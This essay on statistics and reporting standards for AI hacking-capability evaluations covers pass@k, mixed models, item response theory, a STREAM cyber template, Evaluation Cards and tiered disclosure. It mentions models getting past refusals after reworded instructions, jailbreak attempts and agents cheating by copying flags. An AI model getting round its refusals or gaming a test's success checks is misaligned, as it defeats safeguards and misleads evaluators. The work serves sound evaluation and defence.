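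Readers can't calculate a model's pass@10 from its average single-attempt success rate on a benchmark. If a model averages 10 percent because it succeeds a tenth of the time on every task, its pass@10 is 65 percent. If it solves a tenth of the tasks every time and the rest never, its pass@10 is still 10 percent. Authors therefore have to publish either pass@10 alongside the average or the results for each task.

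*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard way to estimate pass@k for a task from N attempts with c successes:

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one success in five attempts, there are ten possible groups of three attempts, and four of them miss the success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 60 percent. Putting the observed 20 percent into 1 − 0.8³ would give 49 percent, and this shortcut is too low on average. The estimator requires k to be no larger than N, so a tester with five attempts per task can't use it for pass@10.

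Recent cyber range papers differ in how they handle repeated runs. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) leads with pass@3, while *RangeFactory* (2026) runs each model once per range and condition. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) selects the run with the most progress in each setting and studies where it got stuck. This is a reasonable way to find obstacles, but the paper acknowledges that it can't establish how common they are.

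If the threat model requires dependable performance, the relevant figure is the chance that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k. It can be far lower than pass@k. On 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Kimi K3 had a pass@20 of 93.9 percent and a pass^20 of 17.6 percent.

### These tasks or tasks like them

Repeated attempts do not make up for a shortage of tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) explains why by distinguishing benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions.

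If the model that solved 20 of 40 tasks solves the same 20 every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50 percent. Its generalized accuracy could still be anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent, because it might do better or worse on another 40 tasks. If the model instead had a 50 percent chance of solving each task on every attempt, ten attempts per task would narrow the range for both accuracies to about 45 to 55 percent.

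M-2 falls somewhere between these extremes. It succeeded in 23 of 45 attempts, and treating those attempts as independent gives an interval of 37 to 65 percent for its success rate. If all five attempts at a task tend to end the same way, the sample is effectively nine tasks, and the interval widens to about 23 to 78 percent. A tester can estimate the interval's width from the data by resampling whole tasks with all their attempts, as *One Success Isn't Reliability* does, though nine tasks are too few for this to work well.

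A claim about a capability threshold needs generalized accuracy, because the threshold concerns attacks outside the benchmark. The author then has to say which wider population of tasks the benchmark represents. ExploitBench's 41 flaws may represent recent flaws in one browser engine, but they hardly represent exploit development in general. A cyber range counts as a single task here, so even a hundred runs on it give no interval for performance on other networks.

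It isn't always clear what published error bars measure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the model's scores as 39.3 ± 2.9 percent on 285 capture-the-flag tasks and 21.4 ± 0.9 percent on ExploitBench. These are standard errors, which readers must roughly double to get a 95 percent interval. ExploitBench has the smaller standard error, although it has only 41 tasks. The 2.9 matches √(p(1 − p)/n) for 285 tasks, so it seems to include variation from the choice of tasks. If the 0.9 also included this, the model's scores on individual browser flaws would have a standard deviation of less than 6 percentage points, or about one of the 16 milestones in each task. That is implausible, so the 0.9 probably covers only variation between runs. Later in July, CAISI reported a score of 24 percent for the same model on the same benchmark, nearly three of those standard errors higher.

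### The mixed model in NIST AI 800-3

To estimate generalized accuracy, NIST proposes a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, such a model is

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = θᵢ + uⱼ, with uⱼ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that AI model i answers question j correctly, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. θᵢ is the AI model's latent capability. uⱼ is the question's random effect, positive for an easy question and negative for a hard one, and σ² describes how much difficulty varies. The equation is "mixed" because it combines fixed values for the AI models with random ones for the questions.

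Averaging pᵢⱼ over the distribution of difficulty gives generalized accuracy. An AI model with θ = 2 answers a question of average difficulty correctly 88 percent of the time. If σ is also 2, its generalized accuracy is only about 78 percent, because the model loses more accuracy on hard questions than it gains on easy ones.

NIST tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). For generalized accuracy, it gave about the same scores as simple averaging, with narrower intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the usual standard error, which divides the standard deviation by √n, produced intervals that were much too wide. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so one model can beat another on the test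 without good evidence that it would also do so on new questions.

The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On the task about tables of penguins, their results were fairly consistent on each question but varied more between questions. On the task about logical fallacies, they varied more on the same question than between questions. In a cyber test, the same comparison would distinguish a model that can't do some kinds of attack from one that can do most kinds, but unreliably.

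None of the three benchmarks tests hacking or has an agent work through a long task. The method also relies on more assumptions than an average does, and 20 or 40 tasks provide little evidence about how difficulty is distributed. But defense testers face similar problems and already use such models. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes them as a way to generalize from a few noisy days of trials. A cyber tester with several models and repeated attempts could reasonably fit one if the report also gives the plain counts.

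### One scale for several benchmarks

Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for exams, uses nearly the same equation to compare models that took different tests. In the version that CAISI uses, a model with capability θᵢ succeeds at a task of difficulty δⱼ with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 percent. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit a table of models' task results, and sets the scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of success. A model that solves a task 20 percent of the time has odds of 1 to 4. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 4, or a 71 percent chance. For its cyber scale, CAISI does a separate fit that includes older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench.

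The method only works if the benchmarks are linked. Suppose model A was tested only on benchmark X and model B only on benchmark Y, with no tasks in common. Adding 100 points to the ratings of B and every task in Y would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the data can't determine which model is better. A third model, C, can link the benchmarks if it was tested on both. As a hypothetical example, assume all tasks within a benchmark are equally hard. If A solves 60 percent of X and C solves 40 percent, A's odds are 2.25 times C's. If B solves 30 percent of Y and C solves 20 percent, B's odds are 1.71 times C's. A's odds are therefore 1.31 times B's, which puts A about 47 points ahead. This comparison depends entirely on C, so if C's training data had included solutions to X, A would look weaker than it is.

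A model tested on only one benchmark can still be placed on the scale if other models were tested on both that benchmark and the rest. CAISI placed Kimi K3 this way using only ExploitBench, and its interval was wider than those of the other models. But the extra width reflects only the smaller number of tasks. The equation assumes that one capability explains success at every kind of task, so a model tested only on ExploitBench that is poor at browser exploits but good at moving through networks will be placed too low, and the interval won't account for that error.

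*BRIDGE* (2026) adds a second number for each task to the equation, which describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones, but it still describes each model with a single capability number. Capability also depends partly on the scaffold, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out for tests of agents. CAISI therefore used the same scaffold and token budget for all models when it assessed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI also used item response theory to estimate that model's 32 percent score on the capture-the-flag set from a subset of the tasks. It marked the score as imputed, and anyone who copies it should do the same.

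### Cost, steps and human time

Several proposals recommend reporting measures that a success rate can't supply. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a low rate can be mistaken for a lack of ability even when the attack is affordable. At $10 an attempt, a 10 percent success rate means an average cost of $100 per success, which is trivial for a criminal who can retry against many targets. This average is very uncertain when successes are rare. One success in ten attempts is compatible with success rates from about 2 to 40 percent, so the true average cost could be from $25 to $560.

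Authors should also say which tasks a cost comparison covers. AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, counting only tasks that both models always solved. This compares prices fairly for the same work, but it leaves out harder tasks, where a buyer or an attacker might have to pay more for the better model.

Counting the steps completed gives credit for partial progress. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps and finished 3 of 10 runs, so its seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18 steps. With only the average, readers could not distinguish these results from ten runs that all stopped at step 22. *RangeFactory* reports both partial progress and completion. Its "chain progress" is the position in the attack chain of the last machine that the agent verifiably compromised, divided by the length of the chain. Depending on the agent, between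 24.5 and 47 percent of the runs that gained a first foothold failed later.

Steps differ in difficulty, so completing 22 of 32 does not mean that a model is 69 percent of the way to taking over the network. The shaded bands in AISI's range charts show the lowest and highest runs, so they tend to widen as testers add runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows. Some models in these charts have ten runs at the largest budget and others have five.

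Comparing models with human experts lets evaluators report results in time, a unit that lay readers understand. AISI's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research put Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at roughly three hours. But Lyptus used 2 million tokens and a 50 percent success rate, and the lower success rate alone lengthens the horizon.

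AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the upper limit of its time horizon is almost unknown.

### The figures to report

NIST's draft AI 800-2 asks testers to qualify their claims. To do that for a cyber score, they need at least these figures:

- the number of tasks, the attempts at each, and the successes, by task if possible and otherwise by difficulty level;
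- the average success rate per attempt, with a 95 percent interval, the method used, and whether the interval is for these tasks or for tasks like them;
- the share of tasks solved at least once, with the number of attempts allowed;
- for a range, the number of runs started, completed and excluded, and the steps reached in each;
- the success rate at several budgets, and the cost per success;
- for a combined scale or a time horizon, the benchmarks behind it, the success level it assumes, and any imputed values.

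Most of these are counts the testing software already records. A developer that considers the results for each task too sensitive to publish can still report results grouped by difficulty level.

A serious objection to reporting intervals is that they cover only sampling error, so a narrow one may make a badly designed test seem more reliable than it is. If a model solves 5 of 100 tasks with 2 million tokens each, the Wilson interval is 2 to 11 percent. In AISI's illustration, such a model might reach 30 percent with 50 million tokens, far outside that interval. Poor realism can instead cause a test to overstate a model's ability. AISI's early ranges, for example, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

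The objection is correct, but leaving out the interval would not fix either problem. Widening it by guesswork would be worse, because readers could no longer separate the measurement from the author's assumptions. It is better to state exactly what the interval covers. For ten successes in ten range runs, the interval of 69 to 100 percent applies to further runs of the same model, with the same scaffold and budget, against the same undefended network.

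## Filling in a standard report

Testers may leave out figures they know they should report, and a reader who isn't looking for a token limit won't notice that it is missing. A reporting template gives each item its own field, so an omission leaves a visible blank. The most developed template for tests of dangerous abilities covers chemistry and biology. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no comparable template for hacking tests, but most of the existing one could be adapted.

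### The STREAM criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how system cards report benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. The three lead authors separately expanded an earlier checklist, merged their drafts, and revised the result after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories.

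| Category | Criteria | What a report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat model; scores that would show the ability to be present or absent; an example task with a response |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of tasks, answer format and scoring; origin and checking of the answer key; details of human or AI graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards and attempts to bypass them; prompts, tools and other elicitation |
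| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and under what conditions; or why there were none, and another point of comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions about risk; evidence that would have changed them; a forecast; time to consider the results before release; disagreements |

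Some criteria are alternatives, so no test needs all 28. A capture-the-flag test with a human baseline and a program as the grader would need 20, because six criteria concern human or AI graders and two apply only to tests without a human baseline.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a list of further items for full credit. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum, one point if it also contains all or most of the further items, and nothing otherwise. Only information in the report itself counts, so a developer gets no credit for human scores if it cites a benchmark's paper for them without repeating them. McCaslin and colleagues hold that a report must fully satisfy every criterion to allow independent scrutiny, but they give half points to recognize honest but incomplete efforts.

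The M-2 disclosure block would earn a full point for giving results under two sets of conditions. It would earn half a point for safeguards, because it records that refusal training was active and that the testers tried no jailbreaks, but not why they tried none. It would earn nothing for uncertainty, because it gives no interval, and nothing for the model version, because it names the checkpoint but does not state whether the developer released that same checkpoint.

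McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page form. Authors fill in one part once per report, covering matters such as threat models and overall conclusions, and the other part once per test. Every criterion has a sample entry. In the entry on thresholds, a score below 60 percent, the average for science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score is only weak evidence that it has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work. In another entry, the developer lists five possible findings, any three of which would have raised the model's risk level, and says it gave the list to AISI and CAISI before testing. The entry on disagreements records that three of the safety team's eight core members objected to the risk rating, and gives each one's reason. A cyber report could use the format of these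 three entries almost unchanged.

### Three reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) grades three reports from spring 2025. All three came out before STREAM, so their developers could not have been following it.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met | Disclosed | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another | Human scores on a virology test; how OpenAI had changed another test from multiple choice to open answers | Confidence intervals on the virology test |
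| Anthropic, Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test | Human scores on the virology test; thresholds for individual benchmarks | Confidence intervals on the virology test; any example from a private set of 33 questions about bioweapons |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test | Confidence intervals on the virology test | Human scores |

Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight more were met only partly, and seven were not met by any report. Those seven include an example question, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The companies could have closed many of the other gaps in their reports by copying one another.

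The missing human scores mattered. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They note that the virology comparison is uneven because the experts took a harder version of the test, in which they had to pick every correct answer instead of one.

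That difference in format also affected o3's results. On the single-answer version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, which created the test, then ran both models on the harder version, where o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, so the easier format had hidden an improvement. Reed and colleagues use this to argue that developers should explain departures from a benchmark's standard method. OpenAI could hardly have done so here, since SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report. But OpenAI did name the format it used, so readers could later see why the two models had tied.

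The grading was careful, but it was not independent because all three graders had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them graded separately and then resolved their differences with the third. The graders sent the results to the companies for comment. They found some subjective judgment unavoidable and settled a few disagreements by vote, so a gap of one or two criteria between reports means little.

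These results are now dated, and nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for reports from 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but Stanford HAI has since concluded that developers disclose less. On hacking tests, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) complains that Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 omits the scaffold, token use and cost behind its capture-the-flag results, although some challenges took up to 30 attempts. The paper promotes its authors' own hacking agent, so they had a motive to find fault. But anyone can check the complaint against the system card, and the missing details concern elicitation, which none of the three earlier reports fully described either.

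### The nearest things to a cyber template

McCaslin and colleagues thought extending STREAM to cybersecurity would be "relatively straightforward". Sixteen months later, the documents that come closest to a cyber version each lack something important. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 cyber report discusses thresholds and evidence but has no form to fill in. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't cover agent tests or how to interpret results. NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers agents and reporting, but only through general practices that apply to any subject.

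*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED), comes closer to a standard form. It asks every evaluator to state the test's purpose, the method, the model's settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. It also links to a report template from CAISI and predicts that such templates will become more common. The post covers AI evaluations in general, so a cyber tester would still have to decide what to report about networks and defenders. In August 2026, the US government completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reported that the document was not public and that officials were still working out how to disclose results.

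### What a cyber version would keep and add

Most of STREAM carries over to hacking tests. The table uses STREAM's own numbering.

| STREAM criterion | In a cyber version |
|---|---|
| 1.i Capability and threat model | Keep; add the target's defenses |
| 1.ii Scores that rule an ability in or out | Keep |
| 1.iii Example task and response | Keep, with a retired or partly redacted task |
| 2.i Number of items | Count tasks and, for a range, steps |
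| 2.ii Format and scoring | Define success, including success by unplanned routes |
| 2.iii Origin and checking of grading criteria | Extend to the grading program and to proof that each task has a solution |
| 2.iv a–c Human graders; 2.v a–c AI graders | Use only if people or models score the attempts |
| 3.i Model version | Keep |
| 3.ii Safeguards and attempts to bypass them | Keep |
| 3.iii Elicitation | Keep for prompts and sampling; move the rest to separate criteria |
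| 4.i Summary scores | Require the average and the share of tasks solved at least once |
| 4.ii Uncertainty and number of runs | Add the runs excluded, with reasons |
| 4.iii Results under other conditions | Require at least two budgets |
| 5.i a–c Human baseline | Require the time experts actually took |
| 5.ii a–b No human baseline | Keep |
| 6.i–v Interpretation | Keep, including the longer forecast for models with open weights |

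The elicitation criterion needs the most work. For tests of agents, its minimum covers the prompts, sampling, scaffold, tools and environment. Limits on time and tokens appear only in the list for full credit, and a report needs just "all or most" of that list. A developer could therefore leave out the token limit and still earn the full point. That does little harm when a model answers a biology question in one paragraph. But in hacking tasks, as AISI's results show, the token limit can change the score greatly, so the budget should have its own criterion. Seven additions would cover the main gaps:

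| New criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Its design and tools | Parts that do security work themselves; the score without them |
| Internet | The access that testers intended | The access that logs show; what the prompt told the model |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time or money; attempts per task | Scores at several budgets; cost per success |
| Starting access | Accounts, network position and information that the model began with | How a real attacker would obtain the same |
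| Defenders | Whether any person or software watched for attacks or responded | Alarms that the model set off; whether they would have ended a real attack |
| Human help | Whether people could step in | Each intervention and its effect on the score |
| Cheating checks | Whether anyone reviewed the successful transcripts, and how | The definition of cheating, the cases found, and the score with and without them |

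The entry for the internet criterion should state both the access the model actually had and what the prompt said about it, because the two may conflict. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) contrasts an OpenAI test, in which agents could reach only a controlled store of software packages, with an outside firm's test environment for Anthropic's models, which had live internet access although the prompt described an offline simulation. A model that relies on such a prompt may attack a real computer as if it were part of the exercise, and a reader who sees only "internet: yes" would not understand why.

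How much a successful attack proves depends on the access the model started with and the defenders it faced. AISI's verdict on Mythos Preview was limited to weakly defended systems that the model could already reach, and it would have been far more alarming without those limits.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that tests can understate real risk when a model fails at something a person could easily handle. For example, a model that gets stuck on a badly displayed login page may score nothing for the rest of a cyber range, whereas a criminal would log in and let it continue. The criterion on human help addresses this problem. Testers who allow such help can measure what a model and a person would achieve together, as long as they record every intervention.

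STREAM has no criterion about cheating at all. M-2's developer could have satisfied every applicable criterion while counting a copied flag as a success.

With the seven additions, the capture-the-flag test that needed 20 criteria would need 27. Some developers already publish part of this. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta names the threat scenarios it tested for, lists the model's tools, and acknowledges that its benchmarks do not cover the full range of cyber abilities. A line about the tester's ties to the developer would also be useful. STREAM covers only one such tie, the developer's part in creating the benchmark, while ISED wants evaluators to disclose the whole relationship. SecureBio bases its own rules for independence and transparency on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

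### Evaluation Cards

One person has to fill in STREAM's form and another has to grade it, which limits how many reports anyone can compare. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, June 2026) describes a mostly automated system that gathers data about models, benchmarks and individual test runs from existing databases and combines them into machine-readable records. The team chose what to record by reviewing 52 papers and interviewing 12 people who run or use evaluations.

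Each score has a path through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a benchmark, a subset of its tasks, and a metric. Under this scheme, a pass@1 score and a pass@10 score on Cybench would have different paths, so nobody could mistake one for the other. The system then computes four signals:

- reproducibility, which depends on whether the record includes the temperature (the setting for output randomness) and the output token limit, and for agents also the scaffold, the test plan and the limits on the run;
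- completeness, the share of 28 fields that contain information;
- provenance, which shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score;
- comparability, which flags scores for the same model and metric that differ by more than 5 percent of the scale.

Researchers can see the missing settings by name. Other readers get a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

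Ghosh and colleagues applied the system to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the body of the paper gives 101,955). Of 50,461 model-benchmark-metric combinations, 96.5 percent lacked at least one field needed for reproducibility. For agent benchmarks, the test plan and the limits were always missing. The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of its fields filled, or about three of 28. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, all results came from a single party. Of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric, 94 showed a difference above the 5 percent threshold.

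These figures describe only what reached the databases, which is less than what testers published. The databases contain no token limits, even though AISI and CAISI state them for their agent tests. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a machine-written description for the system to import. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93 percent for completeness and the rest scored 11 percent. The median of 10.7 percent therefore mostly reflects missing descriptions. This is still a problem for anyone comparing thousands of results, because information scattered across PDFs is hard to use at that scale.

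Coverage of hacking tests is thin. None of the system's 18 subject categories is cybersecurity, and the paper gives no separate figures for it. Ghosh and colleagues file Cybench under software engineering and safety, and CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, under agents and safety. If the software uses the agent label to decide which fields to require, a Cybench result could count as reproducible without reporting the scaffold or limits, because Cybench lacks that label.

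The 5 percent rule also works poorly for small cyber benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks, so 5 percent is only two tasks, and two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much by chance. A cyber extension would need its own category, fields for the seven additional criteria, and a comparison rule that accounts for sample size. The database of test runs already accepts results from AISI's Inspect software, so part of what the extension needs is in place.

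### Objections to templates

The most serious objection to a template is that it rewards filling in every field more than running a sound test. McCaslin and colleagues reply that STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can comply if it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. To discourage empty answers, they ask narrow questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Ghosh and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as proof of a good test. They award no grades or pass marks for this reason, but admit that they cannot fully prevent this misreading.

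The evidence supports the critics on total scores. SWE-Lancer's marks on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist showed that a high score can hide a fatal flaw. The o3 case shows that a completed form's entries are more useful than its total, so developers should publish the entries and not just a percentage. No template can ensure that the entries are true. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), trust in such reports depends on the developer's honesty, and none of the three evaluation-tool vendors it examined signs results cryptographically. A signature could help show that nobody had altered a result, but it would not fix a bad test.

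Templates can also go out of date. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and promise updates, and Ghosh and colleagues commit to a release at least every six months. No cyber version of STREAM has followed, so such promises deserve some skepticism. Careful wording offers better protection. A field for the token limit stays useful when testers raise the limit, whereas a rule that prescribes a particular limit does not. ISED also recommends flexible templates, because rigid ones may encourage gaming.

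The third complaint is that forms burden small evaluators. McCaslin and colleagues answer that many criteria take only a few sentences, as they found when writing the sample entries, and that a clear form might even save time. They did not measure how long real testers need. Some sample entries describe expensive work. In one, 15 experts are paid $200 an hour to take an eight-hour test, for a total of $24,000 before bonuses. But STREAM doesn't require small testers to pay for this. They can get full credit by explaining why a human baseline was too expensive, roughly estimating its cost, and justifying another point of comparison. NIST's draft templates for describing datasets and models are also meant to give organizations with limited resources a starting point, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*.

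Lack of money does not seem to be the main reason for blank fields. Ghosh and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The outside parties had filled in 16.6 percent of the basic reproducibility fields on average, while the developers had filled in none, though they are usually far richer. Some of the outside results may have come from software that copies the settings automatically, which would make the comparison less unfavorable to developers but strengthen the case for automation. A small cyber testing organization could let its testing software record the model version, tools, limits and attempts, and write only the entries that need judgment, such as the threat model, the defenders and the checks for cheating.

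## Deciding what to publish, share in confidence or classify

A tester who has completed a report still has to decide who may read it, because some details of a hacking test could help an attacker. Publication can do several kinds of harm, but each comes from only a few fields in the report. A developer can avoid the danger by publishing less of everything, but withholding the other fields makes its results harder to compare without improving safety.

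### Five kinds of harm

The most serious harm a report can do is expose a flaw that nobody has fixed. If a model finds an unknown flaw in real software during a test, even the name of the program is valuable to an attacker. As an invented example, suppose that a thorough search of one program costs $10,000 in tokens, and that one program in twenty has a serious flaw that current models can find. An attacker searching blindly would spend about $200,000 per flaw. If a report names a program with such a flaw, the cost falls to $10,000. After a fix comes out, the danger shrinks only as users install it, and many organizations take months to do so.

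Publishing working attack code does similar damage, and transcripts can contain it. Transcripts of capture-the-flag puzzles contain little that works elsewhere, because the target programs were written for a competition. A successful exploit-development task, however, ends with an attack on real software, so its transcript should stay private at least until most users have installed the fix. Someone outside the developer's team should still be able to read the transcripts, since they are also the best evidence that a success was real.

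People disagree more about whether to publish elicitation details. An attacker could copy a tester's prompts and tools and get further with a model that is already on sale. For most elicitation this concern seems weak to moderate, because many scaffolds are public and AISI has already said publicly that larger budgets work. The concern is strong for a jailbreak that still works on a released model, because it is in effect an unpatched flaw in the model.

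If a private set of test tasks leaks, later models will probably be trained on them, which makes future measurements less reliable and can't be undone. The leak doesn't put anyone's computers at risk. Cybench has little left to protect because contestants posted solutions to its tasks long ago.

In most cases, the weakest concern is that a report tells attackers which model to use. Attackers can try the well-known models themselves, and vendors advertise what their products can do. Defenders also need to know which models they may face. The exception is a capable model with poor safeguards and little publicity, especially if anyone can download its weights, because the developer cannot fix copies that others have downloaded.

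With the seven additions that would adapt it to hacking tests, the reporting template STREAM has 27 criteria for a capture-the-flag test with a human baseline. By a rough count, seven of them could call for harmful detail, and each has a version that is safe to publish:

| Report field | Possible harm | What the public version can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Example task and response | Unpatched flaws, attack code, leaked tasks | A retired task, or one without its solution |
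| Origin and checking of grading criteria | Leaked tasks | Who checked the grader and how, without the answers |
| Safeguards and attempts to bypass them | Working jailbreaks | Which safeguards were on; how many jailbreaks testers tried and how many worked |
| Elicitation | Better misuse of the model | Staff hours, number of prompts tried, general techniques |
| Scaffold | Better misuse of the model | The kinds of tools, and the score without them |
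| Model version | Pointing attackers to a model | The exact version, for nearly all models |
| Summary scores | Pointing attackers to a model | The scores, grouped by difficulty if necessary |

The other 20 fields include the number of attempts, the token limit, the margin of error, the defenders and the reasons for the cut-off. An attacker might learn from the token limit how much to spend, but could find that out cheaply by trying. A developer that leaves these fields blank for security reasons should explain what an attacker would gain from them.

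### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers for biology

For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out a scheme for dividing a report among audiences. The Forum's member companies developed it in discussion with experts in the field. In the table, an asterisk marks items whose tier may change with the results.

| Tier | Audience | Contents |
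|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific domain; general methods; participants' expertise; models tested*; task examples*; method of analysis*; main findings*; methods and results for public benchmarks; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full threat models*; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results*; elicitation techniques* |
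| 3 | Those who must guard against the risk, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities of a model*; training data; private datasets |

The scheme is deliberately cautious and allows information to reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will create neither an information hazard nor an attention hazard, which arises when a report draws attention to a way of doing harm. If the results reveal an exploitable weakness in a model, the developer should publish them only after fixing it. Information about the weakness may leave the private tier after the fix, or after a set time such as 12 months.

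Eight of the 18 items have an asterisk, so a developer that follows the scheme still has a lot of discretion. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks an ability, because outsiders need the details to check the claim and a failed test gives an attacker little help. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

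This is sensible, but it would work badly for hacking tests. OpenAI has already placed Astra at its highest level for cyber risk. If crossing a threshold justified a one-word report, the public would learn least about the most capable models, even though most of the omitted fields would have been harmless to publish. Developers should have to justify each omission separately.

Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but its members could not agree on this either, so the techniques were left out of the public tier. As a compromise, developers may publish general principles and the amount of effort, such as the hours spent, and share the specifics only with trusted readers. This division is workable for cyber reports, provided the general version is compulsory, as it is in M-2's disclosure block.

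None of the issue briefs that the Frontier Model Forum had listed by autumn 2025 sets out such tiers for cyber tests, and no cyber counterpart appears to have come out since. A cyber version would have to differ from the biology scheme in several ways. Secrecy about a software flaw can have an early end date, because maintainers can often repair the flaw within weeks. Thousands of organizations may have to install the repair, far more than any trusted network could include. The private tier would also have to include whoever maintains the flawed software, because a hacking test may reveal a flaw in another party's program, whereas the vulnerabilities in the biology scheme are weaknesses of an AI model, which its developer can fix.

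### One finding divided among its readers

To see how a cyber scheme might work, suppose testers give an invented model, M-2, five attempts at each of 20 widely used server programs. M-2 finds an unknown flaw in one of them, a file-sharing program, and in three of the five attempts it turns the flaw into an attack that reads private files without a password. M-2 refused at first but complied after a tester reworded the instruction.

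| Reader | When | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| The program's maintainers | Day 1 | The flaw, the attack and the parts of the transcripts needed to reproduce it |
| The developer's safeguards team | Day 1 | The wording that got past the refusal |
| Government institutes and a few outside researchers | Day 10 | The type of flaw, the scaffold, and transcripts without the attack code or the wording |
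| The public | Day 20 | One success among 20 programs, in three of five attempts; the budget and tools; the fact that a person reworded the instruction; confirmation that the maintainers know |
| The public | Day 120, after a fix on day 40 | The program's name, a description of the flaw, and the dates of the report and the fix |

The maintainers receive the flaw but not the jailbreak, because they can repair their program without knowing how to get past M-2's refusals. The safeguards team receives the jailbreak and can work on the refusals without a copy of the attack. By day 20, the public has enough information to judge whether M-2 can find and exploit new flaws, which is what a threshold like Amazon's concerns, without knowing the program's name.

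The developer chose to release the program's name 80 days after the fix. A different developer might wait 30 days for a program that updates itself, or a year for one that runs in hospital equipment. Whatever the wait, it is important that the developer sets the release date at the time it withholds the information. Without a date, a detail that was dangerous for four months can stay secret indefinitely because nobody has a reason to reconsider it.

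The hardest case for this scheme is a flaw that the maintainers never fix. The AI company can't withhold the flaw forever, since users might stop using the program if they knew, but publishing it would also inform attackers. A national cyber agency is better placed than an AI company to decide whether to publish, because it can warn the largest users privately first.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

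Two developers recently had to decide how much of a far more serious finding to publish. In a joint statement published on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Three days earlier, the NSA (the US government's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency) and two other agencies had announced that AI companies had reported such discoveries. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

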